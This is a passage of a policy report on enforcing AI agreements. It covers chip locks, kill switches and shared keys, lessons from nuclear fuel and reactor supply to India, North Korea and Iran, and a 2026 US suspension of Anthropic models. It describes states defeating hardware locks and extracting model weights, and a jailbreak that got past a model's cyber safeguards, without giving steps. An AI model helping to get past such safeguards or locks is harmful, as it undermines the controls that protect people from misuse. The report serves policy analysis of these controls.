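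The amendment says that it does not direct the Secretary to require anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", though it does not forbid such devices. Geofencing would disable a chip outside an approved area. Representative Bill Foster had originally wanted to go further, telling Reuters in 2025 that his planned bill would also stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a later draft called for a feasibility study on slowing chips down, rather than requiring it.

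On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bills will probably become law.

Chip makers have taken mixed positions on tracking. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist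 AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

Remote switches have met much firmer opposition. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, including remote tracking and shutdown. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them. A recipient that suspects a hidden switch will value the chips less, even if there isn't one. Secrecy doesn't help the provider either, since a switch deters a breach only if the recipient knows about it. Under an AI agreement, the provider would have to declare the switch and let the recipient's engineers examine the design.

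### When a lock fails

A state that has the machines in its own buildings has years to try to defeat the lock on them. If it succeeds, what it gains depends on whether the lock protects chips or weights.

Suppose a state has 1,000 licensed chips, each worth $10,000 a year to it. If it unlocks 50 before a breach, it keeps $500,000 a year in value and loses the other $9.5 million. Petrie relies on this kind of protection, since an attacker would have to disable most of a chip's security blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits, and repeat this for each chip. He mainly aims to stop a secret non-state project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a harder case, and under an AI agreement the attacker would be a state.

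Weights have no comparable protection. If a state's engineers extract one readable copy from one machine, the state can install it on every suitable computer it owns, give it to an ally or publish it. The provider cannot undo this by improving the lock afterward.

Suppose the model in the running example loses 15 per cent of its value each year without updates. While the lock holds, a recipient that breaks the agreement expects to lose $12 million, which is more than the $10 million it gains. Once the recipient has extracted the weights, the provider can withhold only updates, and the expected loss falls to $8.3 million. That is less than the gain, so the recipient breaks the agreement. Because the recipient knows whether it has extracted the weights, it can comply while it works on the lock and break the agreement once it has succeeded.

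If the model instead loses 30 per cent of its value each year, withholding updates still costs the recipient an expected $10.5 million, and the breach is unprofitable even if the recipient extracts the model. A lock therefore adds most to deterrence when models lose value slowly. But extracting a dangerous model may do serious harm even when the breach is unprofitable.

Some failures would also release many chips at once. A thief who copied the authoriser's secret key could issue unlimited licences. The authoriser could not change the matching public key on chips already made, because Petrie's design builds it into the circuits. Petrie suggests separate keys for separate batches of chips, so that one theft would unlock only one batch. He would also use different methods of checking licences in different blocks, in case someone broke one method.

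### Who should hold the key?

A recipient may object that a chip that stops working without a foreign signature is effectively a service. Gomes values open weights because states can run and adapt them without depending on a central provider, and a switch would bring that dependence back. The objection is correct with respect to penalties, because the switch exists to make withdrawal possible.

A locked transfer still has some advantages over an API. The recipient can keep its data at home and does not have to compete with other customers for the provider's machines. Cheng and colleagues point out that the owner of an API can also change the underlying model without the user's consent, which is harder to do with a copy on the user's own computers. The recipient is still exposed to hold-up, because the provider could threaten to withhold the next licence unless the recipient made some unrelated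 concession.

Several parties can share the key to reduce this danger. Petrie proposes a quorum, in which a minimum number of independent parties must sign a licence. If k of n key holders must sign, the chips stop only when at least n − k + 1 refuse, so three must refuse when three of five signatures are required. If all five had to sign, any one of them could stop the chips, and hold-up would be easier than with a single provider. If two signatures were enough and the recipient held a key, it would need only one other holder's signature to keep its chips running after a breach.

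Suppose each of five holders has a 10 per cent chance each year of refusing to sign when there is no cause, and an 80 per cent chance of refusing after a real breach. If they decide independently and three must sign to prevent a cut-off, the chance of a wrongful cut-off falls from 10 per cent with a single holder to less than 1 per cent. The chance of a cut-off after a breach rises from 80 to 94 per cent.

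This would also make the benefit worth more to the recipient. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent annual risk of a wrongful cut-off reduced the present value of access from $40 million to about $26 million. With the risk below 1 per cent, access would be worth about $38 million. The provider could ask for more in return and could still impose a penalty.

These gains depend on the holders acting independently. If three of the five are allies that always vote together, they control the switch, and the recipient is as exposed to them as it was to a single provider.

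## What happened when nuclear suppliers tried to withdraw what they had given?

States have not yet tested locked chips or shared keys in a dispute over an agreement, but nuclear suppliers have a much longer record. Since the 1950s, they have given other states reactors, fuel and training in return for promises about how the recipients would use them. When a recipient broke its promise, or seemed likely to, suppliers tried to withdraw the benefits.

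A reactor runs on uranium fuel and turns some of the uranium into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel. A state with a reprocessing plant can dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that about eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb. Under a system called safeguards, the agency's inspectors count the nuclear material at each site open to them, so that they would notice if some went missing.

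### The reactor India kept

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later named CIRUS, as foreign aid. According to an archive's summary of the agreement, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would train Indian staff and pay to design and manufacture the reactor. India would provide the site and labour, and promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the heavy water, a form of water that lets a reactor run on natural uranium.

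CIRUS, the reactor Canada exported, was a risky model. Martin (1996) points out in *Exporting Disaster*, a study for a Canadian campaign against nuclear power, that it copied a reactor designed to make plutonium for American weapons. There were also no inspections because, according to the newspaper Dawn, IAEA safeguards did not exist at the time of the sale.

The CIRUS reactor started up in 1960. In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it must not use American materials in nuclear explosives. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), India has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design. An Indian ambassador claimed that the device was entirely Indian. Sarkar (2019) writes in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* that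 by the summer of 1976 the American government could no longer deny that India might have used US-supplied material.

Canada responded by ending all nuclear cooperation with India, but India still had the CIRUS reactor, which ran on natural uranium and so did not need foreign fuel. India had discovered its first uranium deposit in 1951 and had been producing uranium metal since 1959, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*. Reactors also don't use up their heavy water, although some leaks away over time. Dawn reports that CIRUS went on to produce much of the plutonium for India's weapons. In December 2005, when Indian and American officials were discussing which Indian facilities to open to inspectors, Arms Control Wonk (2005) predicted that CIRUS would cause the most trouble.

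India also kept the designs for CANDU power reactors that Canada had given it under two other agreements, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that many of India's later reactors were based on them. In 1974, Canada could withdraw only future help. The residual value of what it had supplied was therefore close to the full value, and India had complete control of the part that mattered most to a weapons programme.

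### The fuel India lost

The Tarapur power station, north of Mumbai, depended much more heavily on its supplier. America's General Electric built its two reactors, which began commercial operation in October 1969 and could each produce 210 megawatts of electricity. They needed enriched uranium, which is far harder to make than the natural uranium used in CIRUS. Under a 30-year agreement signed in 1963, the United States promised to supply all of Tarapur's fuel. In return, India promised to use no other fuel there, to allow inspections and not to reprocess the spent fuel without American consent.

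The United States kept sending fuel after India's 1974 nuclear test, once India confirmed that it would use the fuel only at Tarapur. In March 1978, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act became law. After a two-year grace period, a country without nuclear weapons could receive American fuel only if it opened all its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors. India had accepted inspections at Tarapur but refused them at the facilities it had built itself.

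India regarded the new condition as hold-up. Its government argued that an American law could not rewrite an agreement already in force. *US blackmail*, an Indian editorial from the time in the Girilal Jain Archive, complained that Washington had just approved a sale of enriched uranium to western European countries that had refused to renegotiate their own agreements. India had a reasonable case, because the plutonium in its bomb came from CIRUS and the United States was withholding fuel under a separate agreement that India had not broken. The United States could answer that India's misuse of one reactor gave its suppliers good reason to ask for more inspections at the others.

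The cut-off took about five years, and most of it consisted of delays:

- **September 1977.** A consignment of 7.6 tonnes fell due. It waited while Congress debated the bill, as India's government told its parliament (Lok Sabha (1978)).
- **Early 1978.** Until then, fuel had arrived fairly regularly. Afterwards there were "considerable delays", according to a later statement to the same house (Lok Sabha (1980)).
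- **May 1980.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license two more shipments, because the grace period had ended.
- **June 1980.** President Jimmy Carter overruled the commission and authorised 39,718 kilograms of fuel, about two years' supply, as ThePrint recounts. Congress could have blocked the order but did not.
- **April 1981.** One of the two shipments had arrived. American negotiators said they could offer no hope of more fuel after the second, and suggested an "amicable termination" of the agreement.

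India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, described those talks to parliament in a debate recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). He said India would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. He also promised that "Tarapur will not stop", whatever the United States did.

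He was right. No international fuel bank existed then, so India needed another government willing to sell. In October 1982, members of India's upper house asked about a decision, reportedly made during the prime minister's visit to the United States, that France would supply the fuel (Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982)). The first French fuel arrived in May 1983. France acted as the American delegate under the 1963 agreement, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), so the United States had helped to find the new supplier.

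It is hard to tell how much the shortage hurt. A U.S. State Department lawyer wrote that Tarapur had almost run out of fresh fuel by August 1979, and that delays had forced it to run below capacity. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified to the U.S. Senate (1980), believed India had enough for several more years. The loss of spare parts may have done more lasting damage. Business India (1993) blames an American embargo on parts for lowering each reactor's rating from 210 to 160 megawatts. Both reactors still had the lower rating in 2010, according to *Nuclear treaty benefits start to flow*, an article by the consultancy Amritt.

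| | CIRUS | Tarapur |
|---|---|---|
| What foreign suppliers provided | Reactor, heavy water, some of the first fuel, training | Two reactors, a cheap loan, enriched fuel, spare parts |
| What they withdrew | Further cooperation, from 1974 | Regular fuel deliveries from 1978; all direct US supply by 1983; spare parts |
| What India kept | The reactor and its plutonium | The reactors and their spent fuel |
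| What India lost | Canadian help with later reactors | Reliable fuel for about five years; nearly a quarter of capacity for decades |

India also lost most of its access to foreign nuclear technology and fuel, and this lasted much longer. Congress did not allow the president to exempt India from the American restrictions until December 2006, and the agreement that restored cooperation reached Congress in September 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. Amritt reports that three of India's oldest power stations, which had been running well below capacity, recovered once they could use imported uranium. The withdrawal harmed India for more than thirty years, but India kept its weapons programme throughout, and the United States changed its position first. In terms of the deterrence condition set out earlier, India's gain from the breach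 was larger than the value of the electricity.

### How the recipient acquired a hostage of its own

By 1980 Tarapur's spent fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, enough for over 100 bombs if India extracted it. India held that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would no longer have to keep its own promises about the material already there. Rowen told the senators that the plutonium had become "a kind of hostage", and that the demand for more fuel was blackmail.

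The State Department took the danger seriously and used it as an argument for sending the fuel. A fact sheet in the hearing record lists what India might do after a cut-off: reprocess the spent fuel, reject the American veto on using the material for explosives, or remove Tarapur from IAEA inspection, which no country had ever done. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told the senators that sending the fuel would do American non-proliferation policy more good than harm.

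The United States had created this problem by supplying the fuel it had promised. Each shipment gave it something to withhold the following year, but also added to the plutonium that India could threaten to extract. Rowen expected the stock of plutonium to reach two tonnes by 1993, when the agreement would end and, in India's view, all restrictions would end with it. He wanted Congress to allow further supply only if India returned the spent fuel. India had repaid only $11 million of the $72 million it had borrowed at 0.75 per cent interest to build Tarapur, and Rowen suggested writing off part of the debt in payment for the plutonium. Two years earlier, officials had considered bringing the fuel back but dropped the idea, partly because they lacked shipping casks.

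The approaching end date weakened the American position, as the theory of fixed-term agreements predicts. In 1984 the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, warned that the United States would lose the power to suspend fuel deliveries by 1993. It urged Washington to have France suspend them immediately, until India accepted permanent restrictions on the plutonium. French deliveries continued until the agreement expired. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (July 1993) reported that the arrangement would end that October, and that some Indian officials saw this as a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

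An AI provider could face a similar threat. A recipient that had extracted the weights of a locked model, or distilled a dangerous model from API outputs, could threaten to publish the weights if the provider cut off its access. The longer the service ran, the more the recipient could publish.

### Oil and reactors for North Korea

The United States and its allies designed their next large bargain more carefully. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its nuclear programme, which centred on a plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. In return, it would receive energy aid and better relations with Washington (Aoki, 2017, *KEDO*). The United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to deliver the aid.

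The agreement promised North Korea heavy fuel oil, which its power stations would use up, and two nuclear power reactors, which would arrive only later. North Korea would receive 150,000 tonnes of oil in the first year and 500,000 tonnes in each later year until the first reactor was ready. The reactors would produce about 1,000 megawatts each and be of a type less suited to making weapons material.

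KEDO would build much of the reactor project before North Korea had to account for its past nuclear activities. But it would not deliver the key nuclear components until North Korea was in "full compliance" with IAEA safeguards, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. IAEA inspectors could demand access to every nuclear facility in the country to find out whether it had diverted material for weapons. A half-built power station is of little use without a reactor, so North Korea would have to satisfy the inspectors before it received most of the project's value.

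| Benefit | What KEDO delivered | What North Korea kept |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fuel oil | About 3.1 million tonnes by the end of 2001, and more in 2002 | Oil still in its tanks |
| Construction | Roads, a port, workers' housing and foundations | The site |
| Training | Study tours and short courses for senior managers by the end of 2001 | What the managers had learned |
| Key nuclear components | None | Nothing |

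Oil was easy to measure. KEDO's *Annual Report 2002* (2002) records deliveries of 559,613 tonnes in 2001 at a cost of $90.9 million. KEDO had installed flow meters at seven power stations to check that North Korea was burning the oil and not diverting it, but coal dust and an unsteady electricity supply often made them fail. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), testimony by the US Congress's auditors, mentions reports that North Korea was reselling some of the oil abroad.

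North Korea could not stockpile much oil in preparation for a breach. At the end of 2001 it held about 296,000 tonnes, close to its storage capacity. It had burned about 453,000 tonnes that year, so a full stock would have lasted less than eight months. Limited storage kept the residual value of the oil low without any special term in the agreement.

The suppliers did not keep to their timetable. GAO found that early oil deliveries were irregular because KEDO was short of money. The first reactor was due in 2003, but workers did not pour its first concrete until August 2002, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that observers by then expected the reactors well after 2010. North Korea caused some of the delay. In April 2000 it withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site in a dispute over their contract, and KEDO's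 contractor had to bring in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan.

### After the oil stopped

In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, which offers a second route to a bomb. KEDO suspended its oil shipments in November. The oil had provided up to 15 per cent of North Korea's electricity, according to VOA, and aid agencies feared that food factories would close.

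North Korea responded by ending the freeze. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors, restarted facilities at Yongbyon and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April it claimed to have nuclear weapons and to have almost finished reprocessing 8,000 spent fuel rods, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The rods had stayed in the country throughout the freeze and, like the spent fuel at Tarapur, gave the recipient leverage against its supplier.

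KEDO withdrew from the reactor project much more slowly. It slowed the work, then suspended the project for a year in November 2003 and for another year in November 2004. The American government wanted to end the project, and the State Department said in January 2004 that it saw no future for it (Brookings 2006). The last workers left in January 2006. On 31 May 2006 KEDO terminated the project, citing North Korea's continued failure to do what the supply agreement required. North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

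The reactors cost more than the oil. The United States gave KEDO $403.7 million, most of it for oil, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Contributions to the reactor project reached about $1.56 billion by the end of 2004, according to *KEDO funding*, a table based on KEDO's 2005 annual report. More than $450 million of this is listed under 2003 and 2004, after the oil had stopped. KEDO demanded that North Korea pay for the losses, according to Fox News' *U.S., Japan Formally Kill Off North Korea Nuke Deal*, but it held no deposit it could draw on.

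Holding back the key components worked as a safeguard. The suppliers spent $1.5 billion without giving North Korea a reactor, nuclear fuel or even a control room. But holding them back worked less well as an incentive. With the earlier discount factor of 0.8, a reactor due next year is worth 80 per cent of its eventual value now, and one due in ten years is worth 11 per cent. In 2002 North Korea was closer to the ten-year case, and it also had good reason to doubt that the reactors would ever arrive.

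38 North's *KEDO* (2021) argues that a nearly finished reactor would have given negotiators real leverage, because North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, would have had to choose between electricity and a weapons programme that had not yet tested a bomb. Nobody can know which he would have chosen, but the secret enrichment programme suggests he wanted to keep both options for as long as he could.

Before it collapsed, the agreement kept North Korea from using the Yongbyon reactor and the 8,000 rods for eight years while the oil arrived. But the freeze was as reversible as the oil supply, and each side could return to its old policy within months. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2009) describes how negotiators tried oil again after the 2006 test, this time in return for steps to disable nuclear facilities. A disabled plant takes longer to restart than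 a frozen one, so the recipient gives up more for each delivery.

### A legal right to have everything back

The 1978 act also tried to make past transfers revocable. Under the U.S. Code, most agreements for nuclear cooperation must give the United States the right to demand the return of the materials and equipment it has supplied, and of any plutonium the recipient has made with them. The right applies if the recipient explodes a nuclear device, or ends or breaks its IAEA safeguards agreement. The act separately provides for stopping further exports to such a country, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.

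The guide mentions no case in which the United States used the right of return, and there appears to be no public record of one. The cases above suggest why. India had received its fuel under the 1963 agreement, before the law existed. A state that has just tested a bomb also has little reason to return its plutonium to the United States. A reactor is even harder to return, because it is a large building and is radioactive after a few years of use.

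The right to demand the material's return may still have some value as a legal claim. A government that refuses to return the material is openly in breach, which makes it easier for the supplier to justify other penalties and to ask other suppliers not to supply that government. The Wisconsin Project's advice on Tarapur followed the same principle. If India would not give assurances about the plutonium, the United States could demand early repayment of the Tarapur loan. If India did not pay, the United States could call in all its past aid loans to India and suspend the current ones, since a lender still holds the undisbursed part of a loan, unlike plutonium it has already handed over.

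### Fuel that has to go back

A supplier can avoid much of this by taking back spent fuel routinely, while relations are good. Rowen noted that the Soviet Union required its customers, or at least those "within easy bombing range", to return spent fuel. He thought India's turning to Soviet fuel might even be good for the United States.

Taking back the spent fuel from Tarapur would have limited India's leverage without removing it. The reactors had produced over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium in about eleven years, or roughly 90 kilograms a year. If India had returned each load of fuel after letting it cool for five years, it would never have held much more than 450 kilograms of plutonium. That is still enough for more than 50 bombs, but the stock would have stopped growing, and the American position would not have kept weakening.

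Russia's arrangement with Iran is the best-known example. In 1995 Russia agreed to finish a power reactor at Bushehr that a German company had abandoned after the 1979 revolution. It promised the United States that it would take back the spent fuel, but Kucia's *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement* describes how Russian and Iranian officials left the terms unsigned for years. According to the Arms Control Association, they signed in February 2005, agreeing that Russia would supply fuel for ten years and Iran would return it after use.

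More than twenty years later, a large stock remains. In April 2026 Bushehr held 210 tonnes of spent fuel and 72 tonnes of other nuclear fuel, according to figures from the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company (The Moscow Times, 2026). At the time, Rosatom was evacuating its staff because of military strikes. By August it had 25 specialists at the site and hoped to have 100 by the autumn if the fighting did not resume (World Nuclear News, *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant*, 2026). On 20 November Russia's ambassador to Turkey said Russia had told the Americans and Iranians that it could eventually take part of the spent fuel (Zakharova, *РФ напомнила США и Ирану о возможности забрать отработанное ядерное топливо*, 2026).

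Some of this stock is unavoidable, because spent fuel has to cool for years before anyone can transport it. But the November offer treats the fuel's return as still open to negotiation, although Iran had agreed to it in 2005. Every shipment under a take-back clause requires the recipient's cooperation and safe access to the site. The clause works best if the supplier refuses to send new fuel until an equal amount of old fuel has left.

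### Did nuclear assistance spread weapons?

India and North Korea are famous cases because they built bombs. Most recipients of nuclear assistance did not, so these two are weak evidence of how risky such assistance usually is.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compared many countries statistically and found that states which received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. He attributes this to the fact that the same materials serve civilian and military purposes, and that a state with trained people can expect to build a bomb more cheaply. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

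The political scientist Matthew Kroenig instead found the main danger in sensitive assistance, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants, weapon designs and weapons-grade material. He and three others responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). If Fuhrmann is right, a supplier should worry about every training course, while on Kroenig's view it can share ordinary power reactors fairly safely as long as it withholds the few most dangerous technologies.

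It is also hard to separate cause from effect with statistics of this kind. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors and training, so some of the link Fuhrmann found may run in the opposite direction. Rowen argued that India's leaders had defended their right to make nuclear explosives since the 1950s.

Nicholas Miller challenges the link more directly in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues it also attracts foreign attention, so other governments are more likely to discover a secret weapons programme. A country that relies on foreign reactors and fuel also has more to lose from sanctions. Miller finds that states with energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons than states without them.

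Fuhrmann and Miller describe two effects of nuclear assistance. It teaches the recipient lasting skills that make a breach easier, but it also creates a dependence that gives the recipient more to lose from a breach. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the assistance is continuing supply. India could keep CIRUS running without outside help, so it had very little to lose by using the reactor to make a bomb.

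### Which lessons apply to AI

Reactor fuel is a good analogy for metered compute and API access because it gets used up, the supplier knows how much it has sent, and the recipient has to keep getting more from the supplier. A reactor is more like a shipment of chips. Model weights have no good nuclear equivalent, because no nuclear material can be copied at almost no cost.

| | Does use consume it? | Can inspectors count it? | Could a recipient give it all back? |
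|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes, after cooling |
| Research reactor | No, it can run for decades | Yes | Hardly, once it is radioactive |
| Metered compute | Yes | The provider's own records show it | There is nothing to return |
| Chips | No, but they wear out or become uneconomic | Yes, if the owner does not hide them | Yes |
| Model weights | No | Only the copies they find | It could not prove that no copy remained |

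A right to demand the return of model weights would therefore achieve little. If India had sent back Tarapur's spent fuel, inspectors could have compared the quantity with the plant's records and confirmed that India no longer had the plutonium. A state that returned a file of weights, or deleted it in front of inspectors, could still have another copy on an unconnected disk, and inspectors would have no equivalent of the flow meters and storage tanks that KEDO could use to check its oil deliveries.

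Take-back makes more sense for chips. A provider could ask for each old chip before delivering its replacement, as a fuel supplier could ask for spent fuel before delivering fresh fuel. This would limit how much computing power a recipient could build up before a breach. The recipient would have to give up chips that still worked, so it would probably want a lower price for the new ones.

KEDO's order of delivery would also work in part for AI. A provider could help a state build a data centre and train its staff, then send the most valuable component only after inspectors had confirmed that the state was complying. But if that component is a set of model weights, the provider loses its leverage once they arrive, whereas North Korea's reactors would have kept needing enriched fuel from abroad if KEDO had finished them.

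Access to AI can be cut off much faster than a supply of nuclear fuel, and it can also be replaced much faster. The United States took five years to move from delaying fuel for India's Tarapur reactors to stopping it completely, and the operators could stretch what they had by running the reactors at lower power. India had to wait for France to provide replacement fuel. An API provider can end access in a minute, but the recipient may be able to download an open-weight model the same afternoon.

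## What did the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours the company had taken both models offline for customers everywhere. The general public got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

The order was a unilateral export control, not a penalty for breaking an agreement. The countries whose citizens lost access had promised the United States nothing in return for access, so they could not regain it by correcting a breach. The episode therefore cannot show whether the threat of a cut-off makes a state keep its promises. It does show how quickly a provider can stop a service, how hard it is to stop it for only some users, and how governments react when they lose access through no fault of their own.

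### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to it, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, AWS. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's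 Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

At 1 pm Eastern time on 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. At 5:21 pm it received a formal order to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. It came in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

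At 9:26 pm, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's outage log, *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). AWS had to act separately because it sold the models to its own customers through its Bedrock service. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

Americans lost access to the models too, although the order concerned only foreigners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

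The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading.

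Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after the government approved the list. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

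### How access came back

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. His letter covered organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list named more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models.

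| Users | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, American and foreign | No Fable 5 | No Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| US organisations on the government's list | No Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic's other Mythos partners, American and foreign | No Mythos 5 | No Mythos 5 | No export control, but Anthropic was still arranging access with the government |
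| All customers | Older Claude models | Older Claude models | Older Claude models |

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconvenienced customers too.

Anthropic also made several commitments to the government. It would let officials test important new models and their safeguards before release, and tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. It would also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a security standard for the whole industry. Anthropic presented these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government dropped the controls after the company agreed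 to them. None of the commitments depended on anything a foreign government had done or could do.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. These letters usually concern sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

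According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in a group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

US law also has a "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. According to the Harvard essay, this rule probably doesn't cover ordinary use of Fable 5, because users receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it stated that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

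The department could reply that users can acquire a model's abilities through distillation. The essay argues that this possibility should not make an answer from Fable 5 a controlled release, by analogy with ordinary software. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

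Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority more plausible, because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

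Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights best, since they are the technology itself. US law is therefore clearer about exporting weights, which a provider cannot take back, than about API access, which it can withdraw at any time. A government that offered API access under a treaty would need a firmer legal power to end it after a breach, or the recipient's companies could challenge the cutoff in American courts.

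The government has kept the option of using such letters again. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that AI companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit their models, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the letter had not needed the review by other departments that a licence application normally gets. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

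### Fast, but hard to aim

Anthropic and AWS ended access worldwide less than five hours after the formal order and little more than a day after Jassy's first call. Restoring Fable 5 took 18 days because Anthropic and the government first had to agree on what would make the model safe enough.

The cut-off was fast but much less precise. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people without recording their nationality. Even a company that knows its direct customers may not know who uses the model through them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that sales software, programming tools and automated agents may pass requests on to a restricted model. An American company could therefore give a foreign employee access without either noticing.

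Mythos 5 was easier to control because its users were a limited number of known organisations. The government could attach a list to the letter of 26 June, and Anthropic could reopen access for the organisations on it. Several weeks before the June order, officials had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecoms company's access to an earlier Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly.

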